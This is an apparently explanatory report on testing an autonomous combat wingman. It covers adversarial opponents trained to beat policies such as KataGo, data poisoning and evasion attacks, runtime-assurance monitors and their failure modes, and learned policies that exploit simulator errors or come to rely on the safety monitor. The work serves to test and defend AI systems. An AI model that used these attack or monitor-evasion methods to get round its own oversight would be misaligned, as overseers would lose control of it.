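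The wingman's training simulator runs 1,000 engagements a second. Simulators with people in the cockpits run in real time, so 10,000 five-minute engagements would take 35 days without a break. Some failures are too rare to find quickly even in the fast simulator. Suppose the wingman fires at a friendly aircraft only after an enemy makes ten particular moves in a row, and a simulated enemy that behaves at random has a 1 in 10 chance of making each one. The failure would then occur on average once in ten billion engagements, or about once every four months of running the simulator. An enemy pilot who knew the ten moves could cause it at the first attempt.

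### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can at least make sure they have tried every simple combination of conditions. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, but a failure may depend on only two of the factors, such as low fuel and a late message. To catch it, testers need every pair of settings to appear together in at least one engagement. Each engagement covers 45 of the 4,500 pairs, and 121 well-chosen engagements cover them all. Covering every combination of three settings takes at most 1,331 engagements, and covering every combination of six takes at most about 1.8 million, which the training simulator could run in half an hour.

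This method is called combinatorial testing, and Manual 5000.101 lists it among the techniques that operational tests of AI should draw on. The case for it comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn and colleagues examined failure reports from several kinds of program and found no failure that took more than six conditions to trigger.

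That result is probably due to programmers writing code that checks only a few conditions at a time. A neural network combines all its inputs in every calculation, so its failures may depend on many more. Dividing altitude into ten bands also leaves the altitudes between the test values untested, and the toy network that gave the same answer at 513 test points shows how much a network's output can change between them. Above all, the ten factors describe how an engagement starts and leave out what the enemy does next. Combinatorial testing can find simple faults and gaps in the operating envelope with few simulation runs, but it reveals little about the policy's tactics.

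### Looking for the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, a second program learns by trial and error to make the system under test fail. It controls the system's surroundings, such as the noise in the sensors and the movements of other aircraft. At each step it chooses a disturbance $x_t$, and it receives the reward

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end,}\end{cases}$$

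where $R_E$ is a large bonus, $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance in state $s_t$. The penalty $d$ guides the program towards near misses while it has yet to find a failure. The logarithms make it prefer likely failures to freakish ones, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A failure that needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each costs 6.9 points, while one that needs a single event with a probability of 0.0001 costs 9.2.

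Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tried this in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is a useful comparison for the wingman because a computer calculated its advice from a model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for collisions and needless alerts, instead of engineers writing it by hand.

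The researchers took 100 encounters between two aircraft and used the second program to control how the pilots flew when they were not following advice. In 18 of these encounters, the program found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. The program also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some of these exposed a coordination fault. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, with one to climb and the other to descend, but in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they drew closer without separating in height. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

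Many of the other near collisions required pilots to act in ways they rarely do, such as steering against the advice for several seconds before obeying it. People had to judge which results mattered. The researchers also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it replaces, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. A program could compare the wingman with a hand-written policy in the same way to find where learning had made the wingman worse.

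For the wingman, a failure might be a shot at any aircraft that is not hostile, and $d$ could be how far the policy stayed from breaking its firing rule. The probabilities are harder to supply. Lee and colleagues had a model of how pilots fly, built from radar recordings of American airspace. Nobody has recordings of how an enemy will fight the wingman, and the enemy will choose its moves deliberately. Testers could assign probabilities only to things that nobody controls, such as radar noise, late messages and passing airliners, and let the simulated enemy make, without penalty, any move its aircraft can physically perform.

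### Estimating how often failures happen

Adaptive stress testing finds failures without estimating how often they occur. Importance sampling gives that estimate. Testers deliberately run too many dangerous engagements and then correct for having done so:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i .$$

Here $n$ is the number of engagements, $x_i$ describes the conditions in engagement $i$, $p(x_i)$ is how often those conditions occur in real operations, and $q(x_i)$ is how often the testers chose them. The outcome $C_i$ is 1 if the wingman failed and 0 otherwise.

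Suppose a friendly and a hostile track cross in one engagement in 1,000, and the wingman then shoots at the wrong aircraft 2 percent of the time. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000, so 10,000 random engagements would probably contain no failure at all. Now the testers make the tracks cross in half of the 10,000. They see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

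$$\hat P = \frac{100 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = 0.00002,$$

which is one in 50,000, with a typical error of about 10 percent.

The estimate can still be badly wrong if some failures have a cause that the testers did not oversample. Suppose the wingman also fails once in 20,000 engagements for a reason unrelated to crossing tracks. The true failure rate is then about one in 14,000. But there is a 78 percent chance that the 5,000 engagements without crossing tracks contain no such failure, which would leave the estimate near one in 50,000. If they contain one, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to one in 4,500. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage".

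Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, so that they could oversample them. They trained it on failures by earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often than the final one. With this network, they typically found a fall by the fully trained humanoid in 33 episodes, instead of 110,000 with random sampling, and a crash by a simulated racing car in 5 instead of about 1,000. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

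They point out that this works only if the finished policy fails in ways related to its earlier versions. The wingman's policy might not, because it could have learned late in training to exploit a simulator error, and its earlier versions would not show the resulting failures. Many of its failures would also build up over a series of decisions instead of following from the starting position. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) handles such cases by letting the tester act as an adversary at every step.

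The answer also depends on $p$, the assumed mix of real engagements. If an enemy discovered the problem with crossing tracks and arranged for them to cross in half of all engagements, the failure rate would rise from one in 50,000 to one in 100.

### Opponents trained to beat the policy

The most direct way to imitate such an enemy is to train one. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which the strongest programs far outplay any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, and trained other programs to beat it. The trained programs could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

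Training the first opponent took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new opponent, using less than 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. The new opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo could search 10 million positions per move. Yet it played Go so poorly that it lost to amateurs. Human experts later learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

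None of this was visible in KataGo's results against strong players. The wingman could likewise defeat the Air Force's best pilots but lose to poor manoeuvres that would normally get a pilot shot down, so testers should not rely only on skilled opponents who fight sensibly.

Developers would naturally try to fix a weakness by training the policy against the opponent that exposed it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defences by training new opponents against each defended program:

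| Defence | Result against a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on positions from the known attack | The opponent won 65% of games |
| Alternate between attack and retraining for nine rounds | The opponent won 81%, using under 5% of the defended program's training computation |
| Use a different type of network | Ring attacks still beat the program |

The percentages in the table come from different search settings, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The defences did help. After the nine rounds, the program usually beat all the earlier opponents it had trained against. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the 65 percent fell to 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But the weakness persisted. KataGo's developer noted in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the retrained program and on the new type of network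 were still variations on the ring.

Later results from other games are no more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training policies for the fighting game Street Fighter against many different opponents made them harder to exploit, but a program trained to exploit them eventually beat each of them more than half the time. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the attacker need not be a combatant. In the strategy game StarCraft II, neutral characters could be trained to make a policy fail. Retraining the policy to resist them did not produce stable training, and it made the policy worse at ordinary play. For the wingman, the equivalent of a neutral character might be an unarmed drone that wanders through the battle.

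An attacker has advantages in Go that it would lack in air combat. The KataGo opponents practised against an exact copy of the program and saw the whole board, while an enemy air force would have to work from wreckage, stolen files or observation. Noise could also spoil a trick that needs precise positions. However, the ring attack worked on programs it had not been trained against, and people could carry it out themselves. It would be unwise to approve a weapon on the assumption that an enemy cannot practise against it.

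Testers should train new opponents against the exact weights that will go into service. Testing against known attacks is not enough, because the defended versions of KataGo would have passed such a test and still lost to newly trained opponents. A determined attacker will probably find a way to win eventually, so it may be impossible to meet a standard that allows no successful opponent. A better measure is how much computation it takes to train a winning opponent, and how often that opponent wins. Testers must also limit opponents to manoeuvres that real aircraft can perform, and replay their victories in a second simulator, since an opponent can exploit simulator errors as easily as the wingman can.

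Training opponents takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which needs no trained opponent and searches directly for varied situations in which the policy does badly. Testers could use MADRID first and train opponents only to test the final weights.

### Proofs about the network

All these methods can find failures, but they cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can show this if the claim is narrow enough. A verifier starts with a range of values for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit in the network could produce. If the final range excludes the forbidden output, the verifier has proved the claim for every input in the starting range, including those between test points. If the final range includes the forbidden output, the calculated ranges may be too wide, so the verifier splits the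 problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation.

With the simple units in the earlier toy network, each case becomes easy once the verifier has fixed which units pass on their input and which output zero, because the whole network then reduces to a straight-line formula. Verification would have found the 512 peaks that the tester missed, but the number of cases makes it difficult. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, and a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without looking at each one.

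Guy Katz and colleagues managed this for a network of that size in *Reluplex* (2017). They worked on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system, which advises turns. Its table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, so developers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce it, each with five inputs and 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast, none of the 42 networks they checked would report that the drone is clear of conflict. They disproved a different claim by finding an input for which a network gave advice that the claim ruled out.

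Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest between seven of them. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but they also include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Size is no longer the main obstacle. The questions about VGG-16 concern slightly altered versions of particular photographs, sometimes with only one pixel changed. A useful claim about the wingman would have to cover wide ranges of position, speed and label for up to eight tracks at once, which is much harder even if the network is far smaller. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Verifiers also make mistakes, and the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

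Even a correct proof about a network does not cover a whole engagement. The proofs in *Reluplex* concern one piece of advice at one moment, whereas a collision depends on a long series of them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters using the same networks. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even though they made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

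Manzanas Lopez et al. (2022) report on a separate contest for verifying a network together with the machine it controls. The 2026 edition had four tools and 12 problems. To do the same for the wingman, engineers would need equations for its radar, its missiles and every other aircraft, and the proof would be only as reliable as those equations.

Formal verification cannot check some of the most important claims about a policy. A verifier might prove that the policy never fires when the recogniser's confidence is below 0.95, but not that it never fires at an airliner, because the policy receives only a label for the target, and that label may be wrong. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends formal verification as one source of evidence for an assurance case, but cautions that it may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

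### Attacks on data and sensors

An enemy may attack the wingman's software without outflying it. Under Manual 5000.101, live fire testing must include four kinds of attack on AI:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect on the wingman |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the data used for training or testing | The recogniser labels one type of enemy aircraft friendly |
| Evasion | Manipulates what the sensors receive | A painted pattern or false radar echo changes a label |
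| Interrogation | Probes the system and observes its responses | Repeated feints reveal when the policy fires |
| Extraction | Recovers information about the model or its data | The enemy trains opponents against a copy |

The manual's definitions are loose. The Department of Defense defines extraction as retrieving information "from data using AI techniques", which describes much ordinary use of AI. The table uses the term as security researchers usually do. Because the manual excludes reinforcement learning, these requirements cover the recogniser but not the policy. Yet the policy can be attacked too. Somebody who altered the simulator's model of an enemy missile could teach it bad tactics, even though it has no labelled examples to poison.

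Poisoning is particularly hard to find by testing, because a poisoned recogniser can behave normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears. The independent test set is unlikely to include it. Testers would do better to check who supplied the data and who could have changed them, which is one reason to insist on a complete data card.

DARPA has run two programs on such attacks. One, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, was announced in 2019 and produced Armory, a public test bed in which researchers can run the same attacks against different defences. The program also supported a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patterns designed to fool image recognition. The photographs matter because a pattern that works as a computer file may fail once it is printed and the light changes.

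DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness programme, announced in 2025, is closer to what the wingman needs. It is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, and to try out attacks on autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles in realistic conditions. Laboratory results cannot replace these tests. Fooling a camera across a street with a printed pattern is almost no evidence that a radar 60 kilometres away can be fooled, and a recogniser that resists the pattern may still be vulnerable to false echoes.

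Red teams can only try the attacks they think of. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers defend against one type of attack and others then get around the defence with a different type. The Department of Defense acknowledges in the guidebook that adversarial testing relies on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong.

### When the search finds nothing

If the wingman gets through a million random engagements without a failure, testers can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate for that mix of engagements in that simulator. They can't calculate such a limit from a directed search that finds nothing. In the ACAS X study, adaptive stress testing found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one.

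A search that finds no failures is evidence that there are none, and the evidence is stronger if the search is more likely to find failures that do exist. Suppose reviewers think there is a 50 percent chance that the wingman has a serious flaw. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9 percent when the search catches 90 percent of such flaws, but only to about 41 percent when it catches 30 percent.

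Testers can estimate the catch rate by planting flaws. They could train 20 versions of the policy, each to make a particular mistake, and give them to a search team that does not know the mistakes. A team that finds 18 has earned some trust. The estimate will probably be too favourable, because people plant flaws they can imagine, and nobody had imagined the ring attack on KataGo. It is still much more informative than a statement that the testers looked hard.

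The report should also give the computing time used, the moves that the opponents could make and the conditions that the search could vary. If an opponent trained for a day fails to beat a wingman trained for a month, that is weak evidence that the wingman has no exploitable flaws. A search that varied only the enemy's movements provides no evidence about how the wingman handles late messages.

According to the guidebook, the uses of autonomous systems are often too complex to test completely before fielding, and many failures with severe consequences are very rare. It recommends that red teams keep attacking the system after it enters service. By then the weapon is already armed and flying with crewed aircraft, so the program also needs a way to stop a dangerous action that nobody found in testing.

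## Limiting the policy while it runs

Runtime assurance can stop a dangerous action that testers never found. A second, simpler program checks what the main controller is about to do and overrides it if necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an American F-16 blacked out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

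### The trusted and untrusted parts

The simplest design, the Simplex architecture, surrounds an untrusted controller with three trusted parts. The untrusted controller is the pilot in the F-16 and the learned policy in the wingman. A monitor predicts whether the controller's next command would make a safety violation unavoidable. A backup controller always has a safe manoeuvre ready. A switch passes on the untrusted controller's command if the monitor accepts it, and the backup's command if not.

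This moves much of the approval effort to the simpler parts. To show that the wingman will not hit the ground, engineers must show that the monitor reacts in time and that the pull-up works, but they do not need to know why the policy dived. The proof still holds after the policy is retrained, because it does not depend on the policy's weights.

Civil aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the usual evidence that engineers built a function correctly. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends putting a "deterministic 'wrapper'" around the software under test, partly because testers can then try riskier manoeuvres in flight. When learned policies flew the X-62A, safety pilots on board could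 also take over. But the department warns that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### When the backup must take over

A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches a limit will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft in a smaller set of states, from which the backup can still avoid breaking the limit. Engineers describe this set with a *barrier function*, $h$, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside.

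Suppose the wingman must stay at least 500 feet from the crewed fighter. It is $d$ feet away and closing at $v$ feet per second, and the backup can reduce the closing speed by 100 feet per second every second. Reducing it to zero takes $v^2/200$ feet, so

$$h = d - 500 - \frac{v^2}{200}.$$

At 400 feet per second, the wingman needs 800 feet to stop closing, and $h$ reaches zero at 1,300 feet, so the backup must take over by that point. At 200 feet per second, the backup could wait until 700 feet.

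A simple switch leaves the policy alone until $h$ is almost zero and then brakes as hard as it can. A smoother kind of safety filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while enforcing the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h,$$

where $k$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. This lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. If $a$ is the braking in feet per second squared, the condition works out as

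$$a \ge 100\left(1 - \frac{k\,h}{v}\right).$$

With $k = 0.5$ per second and the wingman still closing at 400 feet per second, the filter requires:

| Distance (feet) | $h$ (feet) | Minimum braking (feet per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 2,100 | 800 | 0 |
| 1,700 | 400 | 50 |
| 1,300 | 0 | 100 |

The filter starts to brake just inside 2,100 feet, 800 feet earlier than the switch. A larger $k$ would give the policy more freedom but make the intervention more abrupt.

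The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If the backup achieves 80 feet per second squared instead of 100, stopping takes 1,000 feet, and a wingman that begins braking at 1,300 feet ends up 300 feet from the fighter. If the position data are half a second old, the backup must take control 200 feet earlier. The formula also assumes that the fighter does not turn towards the wingman. Engineers can allow for all of this by using the worst plausible values, but the monitor will then intervene more often.

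For a complicated manoeuvre there may be no usable formula for $h$. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from where the next command would take the aircraft, and check that the aircraft stays within the limits. Auto GCAS works this way, comparing the predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. The simulated manoeuvre should end in something the aircraft can keep doing safely, such as circling at a safe height, or it may only postpone a collision. Longer predictions are more sensitive to errors in the data.

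### The record of Auto GCAS

Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from such crashes.

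Auto GCAS was extended to the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will fit it to its F-16s, according to the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

This is strong evidence that an air force can put an automatic override into combat aircraft and save lives by doing so. The counts leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and needless takeovers, so they don't give a success rate. Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy hazard to monitor, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre is enough for an F-16 to avoid it. Even so, Lockheed Martin says the system took nearly three decades of research. A monitor that keeps aircraft apart has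 to predict what the other aircraft will do. The experimental air collision system that Hobbs and colleagues describe chooses among nine manoeuvres.

### False takeovers

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This ranking helped the system win acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection.

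In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when a takeover would feel unnecessary. The researchers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment a recovery could still work.

A false takeover could destroy the uncrewed wingman, for example by levelling its wings while it is dodging a missile. Even a very low false-alarm rate may be too high. If the monitor checks the aircraft ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it will take over needlessly about once every 2.8 hours.

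An enemy could also provoke takeovers. If the monitor keeps the wingman 500 feet from every aircraft, an enemy pilot could fly straight at the wingman to make it turn away. The program could exempt hostile aircraft from the separation limit, but the monitor would then rely on the recogniser's labels to decide which aircraft to avoid.

### Faults that disable the monitor too

A monitor cannot catch an error that comes from data it shares with the policy. If the tracker puts the crewed fighter a mile from its true position, the policy may fly towards the fighter while the monitor calculates a safe separation.

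A single fault can also disable the monitor when the pilot needs it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) covers the investigation of an F-16 crash in South Korea in May 2023. Eleven seconds after take-off, the aircraft partly lost electrical power. In under 30 seconds it lost its inertial navigation, the horizon lines on the pilot's head-up display and Auto GCAS. The pilot was in cloud and could not tell which way was up or start an automatic recovery. He ejected safely at 710 feet.

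A monitor that keeps acting after it loses some of its data can cause a crash. Without reliable navigation, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its developers required it not to intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This is sensible, but the protection can then disappear during the failures in which a pilot most needs help.

Separate instruments reduce the risk but don't remove it. In December 2023 another F-16 lost its main navigation unit in cloud, and the pilot switched to a standby instrument, which was also faulty. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024), the standby instrument had given some wrong readings earlier in the flight. For the wingman, engineers should give the monitor its own power supply and sensors where they can, and have it check its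 instruments continuously. They also need to decide what the wingman does when the monitor fails. Holding fire and flying home is reasonable, but the policy, or a simple autopilot, would have to fly the aircraft without the monitor's protection.

### Policies that learn to rely on the backup

A monitor that is active during training prevents the policy from experiencing the consequences of some of its mistakes. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then tested them with the monitor on and off. In one docking task, policies trained with a monitor succeeded 92 percent of the time with it on and 34 percent with it off.

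Not every policy became dependent on the monitor. Whether one did varied with the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. Deducting points whenever the monitor intervened made dependence less likely. With these deductions, success in the same task still fell from 73 to 46 percent when the monitor was removed, but in a three-dimensional version of the task it did not fall. Hamilton and colleagues trained some policies without a monitor but penalised them for breaking the safety limits. These policies were consistently among the best performers when flying without a monitor.

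Some researchers see an advantage in letting a policy use the monitor. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes it as a "hard safety floor" that the policy can take advantage of. When the researchers disabled the monitor and its penalty, their main performance measure fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on three simulated machines.

Relying on the monitor is a problem because the monitor can fail. Suppose it fails once in every 10,000 times that the wingman needs it. If the policy needs it once in 1,000 engagements, the wingman would violate the limit once in ten million engagements. If the policy has learned to fly up to the limit and let the monitor stop it five times in every engagement, the wingman would violate the limit about once in 2,000 engagements with the same monitor.

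Retraining leaves the proof about the monitor intact but can change how much the system relies on the monitor. Testers should count the monitor's interventions for each new set of weights and also run the policy with the monitor off. Training without the monitor still leaves part of the problem, because after a takeover the backup returns control in a situation it created, which the policy may never have practised.

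### Conflicts between monitors

The wingman would need several monitors, and each could correctly enforce its own limit with a command that breaks another's. With five monitors, there are ten pairs that could conflict. For example, if the wingman flies towards a ridge with the crewed fighter directly above, the ground monitor will command a climb and the separation monitor will reject it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to enforce several safety limits at once. Engineers can use a separate monitor for each limit and have the aircraft respond to the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. They can then verify and update each monitor individually, but the aircraft may break a less urgent limit, for instance by leaving its permitted area to avoid the ground. Alternatively, they can build one system that accounts for all the limits together, such as the Automatic Integrated Collision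 Avoidance System, which protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. An integrated system can find better manoeuvres, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

It helps to separate a weapon's flight limits from its firing limits. The wingman can then leave its area to avoid a mountain, as long as it cannot fire while outside. Holding fire rarely conflicts with a flight limit, except when a missile already in the air still needs guidance.

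### What a monitor can check about a shot

A backup for shooting is easy to build because it only has to hold fire, which needs no complicated manoeuvre. It is harder to know when to use the backup. Holding fire can do harm, for example if an enemy is attacking the crewed fighter.

Hobbs and colleagues define safety through limits on the state of the system, such as its position and speed. Separation and geographic boundaries fit this definition well. But whether a track is a lawful target depends on facts such as whose aircraft it is and what it is doing, and no instrument on the wingman measures these facts directly. The closest substitute on board is the recogniser's label, and a monitor that uses this label cannot catch the recogniser's mistakes.

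Giving the monitor a second recogniser with a different sensor, perhaps an infrared camera to complement the radar, would probably catch some mistakes. But the second recogniser would be another learned component with its own unknown errors, and would need as much testing as the first. The monitor would no longer be the simple, trusted part that made runtime assurance attractive.

Simple rules can still forbid some shots. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge, and airliners broadcast their identity. A monitor could block any shot at an aircraft that gives the right answer or broadcasts as an airliner. Silence would not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off. An enemy could also protect itself by broadcasting as an airliner.

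The remaining limits restrict the circumstances of a shot without settling whether the target is lawful:

| Limit | What simple code can check | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the wingman and the target are inside a stored boundary | Who else is inside |
| Time | Whether the permitted period has ended | Whether the situation has changed since the commander set it |
| Target class | Whether the target's speed and height fit the class | Whether the target is hostile |
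| Number of shots | How many missiles the wingman has fired | Whether it fired them at the right aircraft |

The number of shots is the easiest limit to check. Checking the area requires reliable navigation, which an enemy may jam. Target class is the hardest to check with simple measurements. For example, a rule that allowed shots only at supersonic aircraft would protect every airliner now in service, but it would also block shots at enemy fighters flying below the speed of sound and allow shots at friendly fighters flying above it.

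A limit on shots caps the damage but doesn't make any shot more accurate. Suppose 50 wingmen carry four missiles each and their shared recogniser mislabels a new type of friendly drone. They could fire all 200 missiles at friendly drones before anyone intervened. If each wingman had to wait for a person to review its first shot before firing again, they could fire at most 50 before a review.

### When tight bounds may be enough

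If a commander can choose an area and time in which there is almost nothing to hit except lawful targets, a monitor does not need to recognise them. On the quiet patrol in the earlier example, a recogniser that wrongly labelled 2 percent of non-hostile aircraft as hostile made about 20 such mistakes among 990 aircraft. If the commander instead sent the wingman to a closed patch of sea for 20 minutes, and a non-hostile aircraft strayed into it on only one mission in 100, the same recogniser would mislabel such an aircraft about once in 5,000 missions. Limiting the area and time would reduce the expected number of mistakes per mission by a factor of about 100,000 without changing the policy or the recogniser.

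The guidebook supports approving weapons for narrow uses like this. The Department of Defense describes "task-based certification", in which testers certify a system for limited operations and specific tasks, then add more as it matures, much as human operators gain qualifications during training. The wingman could begin with that patch of sea and qualify for busier airspace later. Testers could focus on a smaller operating envelope, and the monitor could keep the wingman inside it.

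The case for approval would then depend heavily on how well the commander knows who is in the area. If stray aircraft appear more often than the estimated once in 100 missions, the risk rises in proportion, and nothing on board will correct for the error. An area that was empty at take-off may also have refugees' aircraft or rescue helicopters in it an hour later, so a short time limit matters as much as a small area.

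The wingman also flies alongside a crewed fighter, so its area always contains at least one friendly aircraft. While the fighter reports its position, a monitor can block shots that would endanger it. If the radio link fails, the monitor can draw a circle around the last known position and expand it at the fighter's top speed. At 300 metres per second, the circle has a radius of six kilometres after 20 seconds, and it soon covers most of the places where the wingman might shoot.

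Tight bounds work well for defending a ship in waters that other traffic has left. They help much less on an escort mission along a busy coast, where any area large enough for the wingman to be useful will also contain airliners and allied fighters, so the choice of target still depends on the recogniser and the learned policy.

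## Testing learned pilots in real aircraft

Learned policies have flown a real fighter, inside limits that work much like runtime assurance. The fullest public record comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA program that began in 2019. ACE used the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, to test whether pilots could come to trust software with part of their job. The test team started in simulation and moved to a modified F-16 in December 2022. By September 2023, learned policies were manoeuvring the modified jet against a crewed F-16.

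### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA first held a contest in simulation to see whether learning could produce a competent dogfighter. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the best was a policy that had trained against earlier copies of itself. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, had less than a year to prepare. In the finals, on 18–20 August 2020, they fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the top four competed in a knockout round, and the champion then fought a human pilot.

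Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the rules. They worked on Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. Two simulated F-16s fought with guns only, and each policy set its stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. There was no trigger. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

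$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500},$$

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when the damage had used up its "health" or when it flew below 1,000 feet. After five minutes the fight was a draw.

At every step the simulator gave each policy the position, velocity, attitude and health of both aircraft, without any sensor noise. Aiming depends heavily on such accurate data. At 3,000 feet the cone is only about 105 feet across, so if the opponent's estimated position were off by 55 feet, a policy could aim exactly at that estimate and miss. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the winner's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that nobody has perfect information about both aircraft in a real fight.

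A policy from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the competition. It beat Lockheed Martin's policy by 16 kills to 4 in the final, then won all five fights against a pilot with the call sign Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He flew with a virtual reality headset, and APL had designed its display to give him the same information as the policy. Lockheed Martin's policy also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0.

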